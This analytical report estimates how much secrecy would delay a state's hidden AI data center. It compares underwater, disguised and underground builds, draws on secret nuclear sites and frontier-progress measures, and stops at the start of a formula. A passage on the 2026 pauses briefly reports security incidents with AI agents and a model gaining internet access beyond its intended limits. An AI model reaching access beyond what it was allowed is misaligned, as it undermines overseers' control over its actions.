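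Microsoft's Project Natick is the best evidence on the other side. It kept 864 servers on the seabed near Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But those servers contained no AI chips, and Teague and colleagues expect that the pod's dry nitrogen, which helps prevent corrosion, wouldn't reduce faults in the optical links that large training runs depend on.

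A state could avoid most repairs by installing enough spare chips and links. Teague and colleagues say that even this would mean a "severe scheduling penalty", but they don't estimate it in months. With 30% spares, the program in the example would need 130,000 chips, and just collecting them would take 31 months instead of 24.

Building the pods would probably take longer still. It requires skills similar to those for building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. The Chinese company Highlander began testing pods off Hainan in 2021, installed its first commercial module in 2023 and added a second in February 2025, toward a target of 100. Highlander had less reason to hurry than a state in an AI race, but nobody has yet shown that pods can be installed quickly.

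### Whether a hidden site has to be underground

The 21-month delay at the excavated site comes mostly from the assumption that the program would build underground. Teague and colleagues think underground sites would be easier than underwater ones, and that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be "an even lower barrier". Deliveries and staff would attract little attention at such a building, so construction could proceed at roughly a commercial pace.

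This brief comparison comes at the end of a paper about underwater sites and gives no construction times for the alternatives, but it seems right about the schedule. In the example, the disguised building opens 16 months before the dug site, and not having to excavate and line the halls accounts for 12 of those months.

In the example, starting with an existing building would save no time by itself. It would eliminate the 12 months of construction, but the disguised building would still have to wait until month 28 for power. xAI got 100,000 chips running in about four months by using an existing building and also bringing in temporary turbines.

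The more serious objection is that a disguised building might not stay secret. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The site in the example is 15 times that size. Their figure doesn't account for owners who try to hide a site, so it doesn't show that every disguised building would be detected. But a state that takes the figure seriously might accept a longer schedule to build underground.

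A state might also split the chips among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 clusters of 5,000 H100s, each needing only about 6 MW. They expect that a state could hide such clusters and train one model across all of them with an acceptable increase in computing time, perhaps 30% over a single site. A 90-day training run would then take 117 days on the same chips, a delay of less than a month, compared with a year or more for digging. Training on this scale across so many places was unproven when they wrote in 2024, and the program would still need to collect 100,000 chips.

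### Estimated penalties

The ranges below are estimates based on the worked example. There are no public measurements of how much secrecy slows an AI data center.

| | Disguised building | Dug site |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate of the schedule penalty | 3 months | 9 months |
| High estimate of the schedule penalty | 18 months | 36 months |
| Decision to opening, if an open build takes 27 months | 30–45 months | 36–63 months |

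The low estimate for a disguised building assumes that chips and power arrive on time and that design, installation and testing each take one extra month. The high estimate covers a project that can't start work on its power supply until the building is up, as well as one that needs 40 months to collect its chips at 2,500 a month.

For the dug site, the low estimate assumes four digging faces, 8 months to line and ventilate the halls, and other delays smaller than those in the table. The high estimate assumes a single face, which adds 34 months, rounded up to three years. Slow chip deliveries hardly affect this range, because the dug site in the table isn't ready for chips until month 43, so even 2,500 chips a month would be enough.

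A project with several of these problems at once could take longer than either high estimate. The ranges also leave out projects that the state abandons or that other countries discover before the data center opens.

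## How long past secret state facilities took to build

Nobody has published build times for secret AI data centers, but states have built nuclear plants and bunkers in secret since the 1940s. The build times of those projects provide a rough check on the estimate that secrecy adds 3 to 18 months to building a disguised data center and 9 to 36 months to building one dug out of rock.

The table lists the facilities by when work began. Many dates are approximate because they depend on when satellites took pictures and on what governments have since released.

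| Site | Work began | First operation | First foreign detection | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge Y-12 enrichment plant, US | February 1943 | January 1944 | By 1945, through Soviet spies | August 1945 |
| Hanford, first reactor, US | Second half of 1943 | September 1944 | By 1945, through Soviet spies | August 1945 |
| Zheleznogorsk underground reactors, USSR | 1950 | August 1958 | By the early 1960s | Around 1990 |
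| Greenbrier bunker, US | 1958 or 1959 | 1961 or 1962 | None known | May 1992 |
| Plant 816, China | February 1967 | Never; halted in 1984 | Not public | 2002 |
| Natanz main plant, Iran | 2000 or 2001 | February 2007 | About late 2001 | August 2002 |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Mid-2001 | Never; bombed in September 2007 | 2005 or earlier | October 2007 |
| Kangson suspected enrichment plant, North Korea | About 2002 | Possibly 2003 | Reportedly years before 2018 | 2018 |
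| Fordow, Iran | 2006, after earlier tunneling | December 2011 | Some years before 2009 | September 2009 |
| Yongbyon centrifuge hall, North Korea | April 2009 | November 2010 | Not public | November 2010 |
| Pickaxe Mountain, Iran | 2020 | Apparently not by August 2026 | Iran announced it | 2020 |

### Iran

A uranium bomb needs enriched uranium, which contains an unusually high share of the isotope uranium-235. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes by weight. Iran Watch's *Natanz* says construction of Iran's main enrichment complex began in 2001, although the Carnegie Endowment (2003) gives 2000. The complex's pilot plant started in October 2003, and its large underground plant started in February 2007.

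Natanz was secret for only a small part of that time. By December 2002, American analysts had suspected for about a year that Iran was building an enrichment plant there, according to a trade report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). Around mid-2002 they gave the coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and in August an Iranian exile group revealed the site publicly. The main plant didn't open for another four and a half years, and Iran suspended enrichment for about two of those years during talks with European governments. Secrecy therefore can't explain most of the six-year build.

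Fordow, a smaller plant in a mountain near Qom, stayed secret for longer, but when construction began is disputed. Iran said it began in the second half of 2007, according to NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant*, while the United States said 2006. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* found no construction in an image from June 2006 and renewed activity in one from June 2007. CBS News' *Diplomats* (2009) reported that diplomats citing IAEA documents said work had started in 2002, stopped in 2004 and resumed in 2006. These accounts are compatible if Iran dug the tunnels first and fitted them out later.

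American officials had known about the site for several years when the United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009. But their talking points, in *Official Comments Qom Disclosure*, say they became more confident only that year that it was for enrichment. The plant began operating in December 2011, 27 months after its exposure. Iran no longer had to hide the site during those months, so something else must have delayed it, perhaps the supply of centrifuges, sanctions or a lack of urgency.

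Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex 2 kilometers from Natanz, gives a better idea of how long digging takes without much secrecy. Iran announced in 2020 that it was building an underground workshop there to assemble centrifuges. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes heavy construction until April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026, and then a surge that probably reflects work inside the tunnels. CSIS judged from images up to August 2026 that the site probably couldn't enrich uranium yet. Israeli intelligence reportedly claimed that Iran had moved centrifuges there the previous fall, which CSIS could neither confirm nor rule out.

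*Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that Iran was still barring inspectors from Pickaxe Mountain in late November. The site has been under construction for around six years and, as far as anyone outside Iran can tell, has not opened, even though Iran concealed only what was inside. War has probably slowed construction, and Iran may not have been in a hurry before that.

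Iran has dug faster at Behjatabad, 62 kilometers from Pickaxe Mountain. Work there first became visible in December 2025, and by November 24, 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances. The Institute for Science and International Security called the pace unusually fast. Nobody outside Iran seems sure what the site is for, and one analyst told Cook that it could be a missile base. Still, independent analysts had published its location less than a year after the first visible work.

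### Syria and North Korea

Al Kibar is the closest precedent for a disguised building. Satellite images show that construction began between April 26 and August 4, 2001, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008). Imagery released later showed the main building well under way by September 2003 (Taipei Times, 2007). Syria therefore put up much of the shell in little more than two years and spent another four finishing the site.

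In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials said that after finishing the reactor hall, the builders added thin walls and a false roof so that its outline no longer resembled that of the North Korean reactor it copied. The builders didn't complete the pipeline and pump house for bringing cooling water from the Euphrates until August 2007. The officials thought the reactor needed a few more weeks or months of testing, but Israel bombed it on September 6.

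According to the briefing, analysts found the building in 2005 or 2006 but recognized it as a reactor only in the spring of 2007, when they obtained photographs taken inside. A senior American official told reporters in 2007 that analysts had been looking at the site since its early days. On either account, the disguise concealed the building's purpose for at least a year after foreign analysts had found it. The disguise worked partly because the building had no visible sign of a massive electricity supply, ventilation or cooling, all of which a large data center needs.

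North Korea built much faster at Yongbyon. In November 2010 it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. His hosts said they had started work in April 2009, only 19 months earlier. Hecker doubted that North Korea could have made and mastered so many centrifuges in that time, and suspected it had developed them elsewhere.

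One candidate is Kangson, near Pyongyang, where a large building went up around 2002. Independent analysts identified it publicly in 2018. They disagreed about whether it enriched uranium or made centrifuge parts, and its opening date is mostly a guess.

At Yongbyon, engineers put the centrifuges in an existing building and may already have had much of the equipment. A state with a stock of undeclared AI chips and an empty factory would be in a similar position, but it would need much more electricity.

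### Cold War tunnels

In February 1967, China began digging Plant 816, a plutonium complex inside a mountain near Chongqing. More than 60,000 soldiers worked on it, and excavation took about eight years. In 1984, when it no longer expected a major war, China halted the project with the reactor unfinished.

The soldiers dug out about 1.5 million cubic meters of rock, or roughly 500 cubic meters a day. At that rate, digging out the 300,000 cubic meters in the earlier example of an underground data center would take about 19 months, compared with 12 in the example. Modern equipment is much faster than what China had in the 1960s, so 12 months still seems plausible, but it leaves little room for problems.

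Around 1969, China began building an above-ground plutonium plant at Guangyuan, in Sichuan, and started its reactor in late 1973. Guangyuan and Plant 816 were both secret, so the difference in their construction times comes from the digging at Plant 816 and from priority. Guangyuan was the faster way to a second source of plutonium, and China needed Plant 816 less once Guangyuan was running.

In February 1950, Stalin's government ordered an underground plutonium complex at Zheleznogorsk, in Siberia. Tens of thousands of prisoners and soldiers worked on it, and the first reactor started eight and a half years after the order. At Seversk, another secret Siberian city, the first reactor was above ground and started six years and eight months after the government's decision. The underground reactor took about 22 months longer. In the earlier example, the dug site opened 16 months after the disguised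 building.

Some underground sites were built faster. The Greenbrier bunker, a shelter for the US Congress beneath a West Virginia hotel, took about three years. It was a relatively simple building, with about one hectare of floor and no industrial machinery. The hotel was adding a new wing at the time, which gave the builders an excuse for the concrete, trucks and noise. The bunker stayed out of the news until the Washington Post exposed it in 1992, about 30 years after it was completed.

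### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, shows that secret construction can be very fast. The US Army broke ground for the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in February 1943. Its first set of magnetic separators failed, but another was working by January 1944. At Hanford, in Washington State, the first reactor took about a year to build and started 20 months after the Army chose the site. By comparison, a 100 MW data center built openly typically takes 2 to 3.5 years from the decision to build.

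Hanford's reactors were also the first large ones anyone had built, and engineers had to design many of the parts while crews were preparing the ground. If technical difficulty alone decided how long these projects took, Hanford should have been one of the slowest.

Money and labor help explain the Manhattan Project's speed. It cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. A rich state could match this for a data center but wouldn't need to, because a site with 100,000 H100s costs about $5 billion and takes thousands of workers. The government also paid for several approaches to making bomb material at once, because it didn't know which would work. A hidden AI program could similarly order spare generators or prepare two sites.

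Wartime priority would be harder to reproduce. The Manhattan Project could take scarce materials from other users, and American factories made almost everything it needed. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent it more than 13,000 metric tons of silver for the magnets at Oak Ridge. A government today could give a secret project first claim on domestic steel, transformers and turbines, but not on chips from foreign companies. China could requisition Huawei's chips, but this would take them from its declared data centers, and inspectors might notice the shortfall.

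No state could now recreate the lack of observation from above that helped keep Hanford secret. No enemy aircraft flew over the United States, and reconnaissance satellites didn't exist until 1960. The United States cleared hundreds of square miles at Hanford and housed about 45,000 construction workers in a camp, apparently without Germany or Japan finding out. Newspapers agreed to avoid the subject. Soviet spies did learn about the project, and they would have been harder to stop if the workers had carried phones.

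The Army didn't try to make Hanford or Oak Ridge invisible. Local people could see that the government was building something huge, but most of the workers didn't know what it was for. When only a site's purpose is secret, crews can work in the open, with large deliveries and round-the-clock shifts. That's the main reason to take the low estimate for a disguised data center seriously. But the disguise would have to withstand better surveillance than in 1943, and the people who install AI chips would know what they were installing.

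### Separating secrecy from difficulty

Open facilities of a similar kind give some idea of how long each project would have taken anyway.

| Secret site | Time from first work | Open comparison | Time from first work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz main plant | About 6 years | Urenco centrifuge plant, New Mexico | Just under 4 years |
| Al Kibar | Over 6 years, unfinished | Calder Hall reactor, Britain | Just under 3 years |
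| Greenbrier | About 3 years | Cheyenne Mountain command center, Colorado | About 5 years |
| Hanford, first reactor | About 1 year | Savannah River, first reactor, South Carolina | Just under 3 years |

Excluding Iran's two-year suspension, Natanz took about as long as the Urenco plant. This comparison favors Iran, because Urenco was building for commercial production and Natanz opened with only a small fraction of its centrifuges. But Urenco had decades of experience with centrifuges, while Iran was still learning to run them.

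Al Kibar seems to have a penalty of more than three years, well above the high estimate of 18 months for a disguised data center. The penalty disappears when Al Kibar is compared with North Korea's original reactor at Yongbyon, which also took about six years but had no comparable disguise. Syria had less industry than either Britain or North Korea and depended on equipment from abroad, so the long construction time may have more to do with skills and supplies than with disguise.

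The two secret American projects were built faster than their open counterparts. Savannah River, which the government had publicly announced, opened in 1953. Its designers already knew how to build a plutonium reactor, so the gap is striking even though its reactors were of a different and more complicated type. The comparison between the Greenbrier and Cheyenne Mountain is weaker evidence because Cheyenne Mountain was a much more complex installation.

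These four pairs can't establish precisely how much secrecy delays construction. They suggest that a state's priorities and its access to equipment affect construction times more than secrecy does, and that secrecy matters most when it forces builders underground or cuts them off from suppliers. This fits the worked example, in which digging added far more time than disguise. The historical cases don't justify narrowing the ranges, and the high estimates may be too low for a state with weak industry.

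### Sites missing from the record

The table can include only sites that someone discovered or that a government revealed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA's older inspection system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons in secret plants while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments then gave inspectors more power to look beyond declared sites. Baker found no known major failures of this strengthened system, but a site that nobody has found would not count as a known failure.

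Secret construction probably looks slower than it is because some sites are missing from the record. A project that takes ten years gives foreign agencies more images to examine and more chances to recruit an informant than one that takes two. The fastest sites are therefore the least likely to be found during construction, and some may never be found. The Greenbrier, for example, took about three years to build and apparently escaped detection for three decades.

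Leaving out the failures, by contrast, makes build times look shorter. States often abandon secret sites when others find them early, and a site that never opens has no build time to average. Excluding Kangson because its dates are so uncertain, the seven sites in the table that opened have a median build time of about 3 years. Adding the time spent so far on the three that didn't open (Plant 816, Al Kibar and Pickaxe Mountain) raises the median to between 5 and 6 years. The longer figure is more relevant to a state planning a secret site, because the state can't know in advance whether it will finish the project.

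The known cases are also biased toward countries whose secrets are more likely to come out. Historians know a lot about Hanford and Zheleznogorsk because the United States published its records and the Soviet Union collapsed. Foreign agencies found the Iranian and Syrian sites partly because they were watching those countries closely. Baker notes that the IAEA relies mainly on voluntary tips from such agencies to find undeclared sites. A powerful state that attracts less scrutiny or keeps its secrets better could have a quite different record, and might also be more capable of building a large data center.

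### What carries over to data centers

Digging into rock is as hard for a data center as for a centrifuge plant, and a secret data center has the same problems with trusted workers, cover stories and foreign suppliers. The nuclear cases also suggest that a facility may not open soon after its shell is finished. Al Kibar needed about four more years after its main building was well under way, and Fordow needed more than two years after it was exposed.

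Power and cooling would be harder for a data center than for most of these sites. Fordow has room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran Watch puts the output of Iran's basic model at less than 1 separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment, per machine each year. Modern centrifuges use around 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Even if Iran's machines needed ten times as much, the plant's centrifuges would draw less than 200 kilowatts on average:

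3,000 SWU per year × 500 kilowatt-hours per SWU ÷ 8,760 hours per year ≈ 170 kilowatts

The data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs roughly 150 MW, almost 900 times as much. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the site would have to get rid of about six times as much heat as Al Kibar, which was designed for 25 MW and needed a pipeline to a river for cooling.

On the other hand, data centers don't require exotic technology. Iran spent years learning to make and run centrifuges because it couldn't buy a finished plant. A state that can get AI chips can install them with ordinary engineers, and many countries already have people who have built data centers. A secret data center would therefore probably take less time to build than the nuclear facilities did, if the state can get the chips.

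The other major difference is how much a delay sets a project back. An enrichment plant that opens three years late still makes usable material, and the amount needed for a bomb doesn't increase in the meantime. Baker cites the IAEA's estimate of that amount, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium can also be stored, so a state can stockpile it slowly. Iran could leave Fordow idle for two years and resume without losing much of its earlier work.

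AI chips lose value during a delay because newer ones do much more work with the same electricity. Older chips can still perform as many operations as when they were bought, so they might be enough to reach a fixed danger threshold. But the program would need to replace them or use many more to compete with frontier AI projects.

This difference also affects how hard a state would push to finish. Governments could tolerate slow nuclear projects because the result would still be useful even if it came late, and some of the delays in the table reflect that patience. A state trying to catch up in AI would have much more reason to rush, so it might build faster than Iran or Syria did. It would also have more reason to choose a disguised building over a tunnel, even if the tunnel would be harder to discover.

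## How far the frontier moves in a year

A delay leaves a hidden program further behind when the frontier moves faster. Some researchers measure the frontier's pace by the inputs to models, such as chips and training compute, while others test the finished models.

### Compute and chips

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or around 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI. The 90% interval for the yearly rate in Epoch AI's research summary is 4 to 6. Over four years, compute would grow 256-fold at the low end of that range and almost 1,300-fold at the high end.

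The largest clusters (groups of chips wired together to work as one machine) have grown more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that their performance rose 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, about half from adding chips and half from using faster ones. That pace seems to be holding. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about 2.5 times as many as Colossus 2 has now.

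Longer training runs explain part of the gap between the two rates. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 gives 3.5, which leaves another factor of about 1.4 to explain. It probably comes from developers calculating at lower precision and using more of their chips in a single run.

The chips themselves improve much less. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt rises 1.6-fold a year. Performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but unevenly. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A program that buys its chips a year late could therefore miss almost no improvement or a whole generation of chips, depending on the timing.

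### Better methods

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, largely because researchers define it differently. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. The training compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, a reduction of just under threefold a year.

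The highest figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher looked at how much compute later developers needed to match a capability score someone else had already reached. This is closer to a hidden program's situation, since it also follows others. But later developers can learn from the outputs of stronger models, so a catch-up rate reflects copying as well as better methods.

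A rate of 60 times per year also seems very unlikely to last. If it did, the compute needed to match Grok 4 would fall by a factor of 13 million over four years, and one H100 could train such a model in little more than a day.

### Test scores

According to Globaia, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of more than fifty benchmarks into one score for each model. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The index is useful for measuring delays because the best score has risen at a fairly steady rate.

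Epoch AI estimates the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. Estimates that start in April 2024 give about 15 points a year.

The best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a gain of about 41 points in three and a half years, or 12 a year. The average is below the recent rate because the best score rose slowly at first. GPT-4o, released fourteen months after GPT-4, scored less than 3 points higher. A year's delay would have put a hidden program only slightly behind in 2023, but about 12 points behind if the delay began in December 2024, which is the gap between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

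Anthropic's models give some idea of what these numbers mean in practice. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in late 2023 Claude couldn't look at a photo or search the internet. By late 2025, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat app. Claude 2.1 (November 2023) scores 118, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) scores 147. The 29-point gap is about two years of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

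The index can't measure short delays well, because the 90% interval for a recent top model, Claude Fable 5, extends about 3 points either way, which is nearly three months of progress.

Globaia now puts the best score at 174. That score probably belongs to Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If so, the frontier gained 7 points in about two months. However, Globaia scores GPT-4 at 122, about four points below Epoch AI's figure, so it may be using a different edition of the index.

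### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR bases task length on how long skilled people take, and most of the tasks involve software.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it replaced some flawed tasks, added longer ones and reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the new pace at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while his coauthor Eli Lifland chose 4.5.

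METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by spring 2026. This makes extrapolation risky. Doubling every four months for four years would turn 16 hours into more than 30 years of full-time work, and nobody has a set of tasks that could test this.

### What a delay costs on each measure

The table converts each rate into the change over one, two and four years, assuming that the rate stays constant.

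| Measure | Rate | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 5× a year | 5× | 25× | 625× |
| Performance of the largest clusters | 2.5× a year | 2.5× | 6× | 39× |
| Chip performance per watt | 1.6× a year | 1.6× | 2.6× | 6.6× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year | 1.5× | 2.2× | 4.9× |
| Algorithmic progress, low estimate | 3× a year | 3× | 9× | 81× |
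| Algorithmic progress, high estimate | 60× a year | 60× | 3,600× | 13 million× |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14–15 points a year | 14–15 points | 28–30 points | 56–60 points |
| Time horizon, slower estimate | doubles every 4 months | 8× | 64× | 4,100× |
| Time horizon, faster estimate | doubles every 89 days | 17× | 300× | 87,000× |

These rows overlap, so they can't be added together. Faster chips are part of the growth in clusters, and bigger clusters are part of the growth in training compute. The index and the time horizon measure the results of that compute and of better methods. Counting a year's delay as 5-fold less compute plus 14 fewer points on the index would count much of the same loss twice.

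Training compute and algorithmic progress are the only two of these measures that researchers combine, multiplying them to get effective compute. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic progress adds 3-fold, the low estimate, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. The definitions still have to match. A catch-up rate of 60 describes how much less compute others need each year to repeat what the leaders have done, so multiplying it by 5 would greatly overstate how fast the leaders are advancing.

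The public scores also leave out models that developers haven't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The real frontier is therefore probably somewhat ahead of the published one.

### Reasons the pace could slow

A hidden site takes two and a half to five years from decision to opening, so its planners have to guess how fast the frontier will move over that time. Much of the argument that progress will slow is about compute.

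Epoch AI argues that bigger projects take longer to plan and build, and that investors will want to see returns from one generation before paying for the next. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year in mid-2025. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, or around 2035 if lead times lengthen. Epoch AI thought developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, until around 2027, by taking chips from other work.

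Training runs can't keep getting longer either. If a run would take more than about nine months, a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced the growth from longer runs, training compute would rise about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Over four years, it would grow about 160-fold, roughly a quarter of the figure in the table.

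The leading companies have also been growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of the chips, their growth will depend on total production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so there is limited room to speed up production.

Power is a related constraint. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the largest clusters doubled every year. At that rate, if the largest cluster needs one gigawatt today, the largest in four years will need 16. New American grid connections already take four years on average. Companies can build their own gas plants, as xAI did, and split a training run between sites, but they seem unlikely to manage this at 16 times the present scale without losing some time.

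The rapid growth in time horizons may have a temporary cause. Developers have recently put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. They could increase this compute quickly because it started as a small share of their spending. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share.

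### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026 after security incidents involving their own AI agents. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

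In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them got limited internet access through a configuration error. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to the title of The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

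These pauses were too short to help a hidden program much. Two weeks and 11 days total 25 days, or about one point of progress on the index. Even that estimate assumes all frontier progress stopped, but the August pause covered only some of OpenAI's training, and other companies carried on.

A lasting slowdown would matter far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary one, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the owner of Colossus 2. According to The Indian Express, President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. The scores show no sign of a slowdown so far.

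### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect faster progress is that developers now use AI to do much of their research. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test scores, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

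METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, including the unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance explained about 80% of the current acceleration. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

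It is less clear how far this applies to the whole frontier. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but says that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in early 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

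The public scores fit the lower figure better. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 13 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. It then rose by about 18 points a year until GPT-6 Astra, or 1.4 times as fast. This check is crude because it rests on three models whose scores are each uncertain by a few points. Epoch AI also still describes the trend since 2024 as linear.

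### Is there a self-sustaining loop?

In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement in AI would speed up research enough to bring the next improvement at least as quickly, even if the developer stopped adding chips and staff. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it.

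The pace doubled, but that doesn't show it will double again. CNA reports that METR found AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Human researchers still direct the work. Anthropic also kept adding compute throughout the period. Steady growth in compute can't explain why progress sped up, but progress might well have been slower without it. Nobody yet knows whether AI assistance can keep research accelerating with a fixed number of chips.

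The employees' own estimates also suggest this. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, yet the models improved only about twice as fast. Either the employees are exaggerating or most of the extra work doesn't lead to better models. They may well be exaggerating. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

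On the other hand, METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. It also reported "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon." Forecasters have also recently underestimated the pace. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The evidence against a loop is therefore mostly that it hasn't happened yet, which is weak evidence that it won't happen before a project opens in 2030.

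### The pace over a multi-year build

The table shows how much the best index score would rise during a build under different assumptions. The multipliers of 1.4 and 1.9 are probably too high, because the 14-point rate already includes some of the recent acceleration.

| Pace of the frontier | Gain in 24 months | Gain in 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year, as for models without reasoning | 12 points | 24 points |
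| 14 points a year | 28 points | 56 points |
| 1.4 times as fast (about 20 a year) | 39 points | 78 points |
| 1.9 times as fast (about 27 a year) | 53 points | 106 points |
| 14 points in the first year, doubling every year | 42 points | 210 points |

An estimate of 14 points a year for the next two years looks more likely to be too low than too high. Companies are already building the data centers that will open by 2028, and AI assistance is speeding up at least one leading developer. Limits on power, money and the length of training runs should slow progress mainly after that. A state that needs two and a half years to construct a disguised building would finish before most of these limits could help it by slowing the frontier, while one that needs four years for an underground site might benefit somewhat.

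If progress compounds, the state with the excavated site would be much worse off. In the last row of the table, the frontier gains 112 of its 210 points in the fourth year, so a state that loses that year misses eight times as many points as one that loses the first.

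## Calculating how far behind a hidden site is when it opens

A short formula gives how far behind the frontier a hidden site is when it opens, based on the site's build time and the pace of the frontier. Its inputs are uncertain, so the results below are illustrative and are better for comparing kinds of projects than for predicting dates.

### The formula

Start on the day a state decides to build, and count the frontier's training compute on that day as 1 unit. The formula needs five numbers:

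- g is the factor by which frontier training compute grows each year.
- a is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for the same result each year.
- T is the number of years from the decision until the program finishes its first trained model.
- s is the relative size, meaning the training compute the site can supply as a fraction of the frontier's on decision day.
- d is the number of years by which the program's methods trail the frontier's when it finishes that model.

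After T years, frontier training compute has grown to g^T units. Frontier developers have also improved their methods over those T years, which multiplies the value of their compute by a^T, so their effective compute is g^T × a^T.

The hidden program has only s units, because the state fixed the size of the site at the start. Its methods are d years behind, so they multiply its compute by a^(T − d). Dividing the frontier's effective compute by the program's gives the shortfall:

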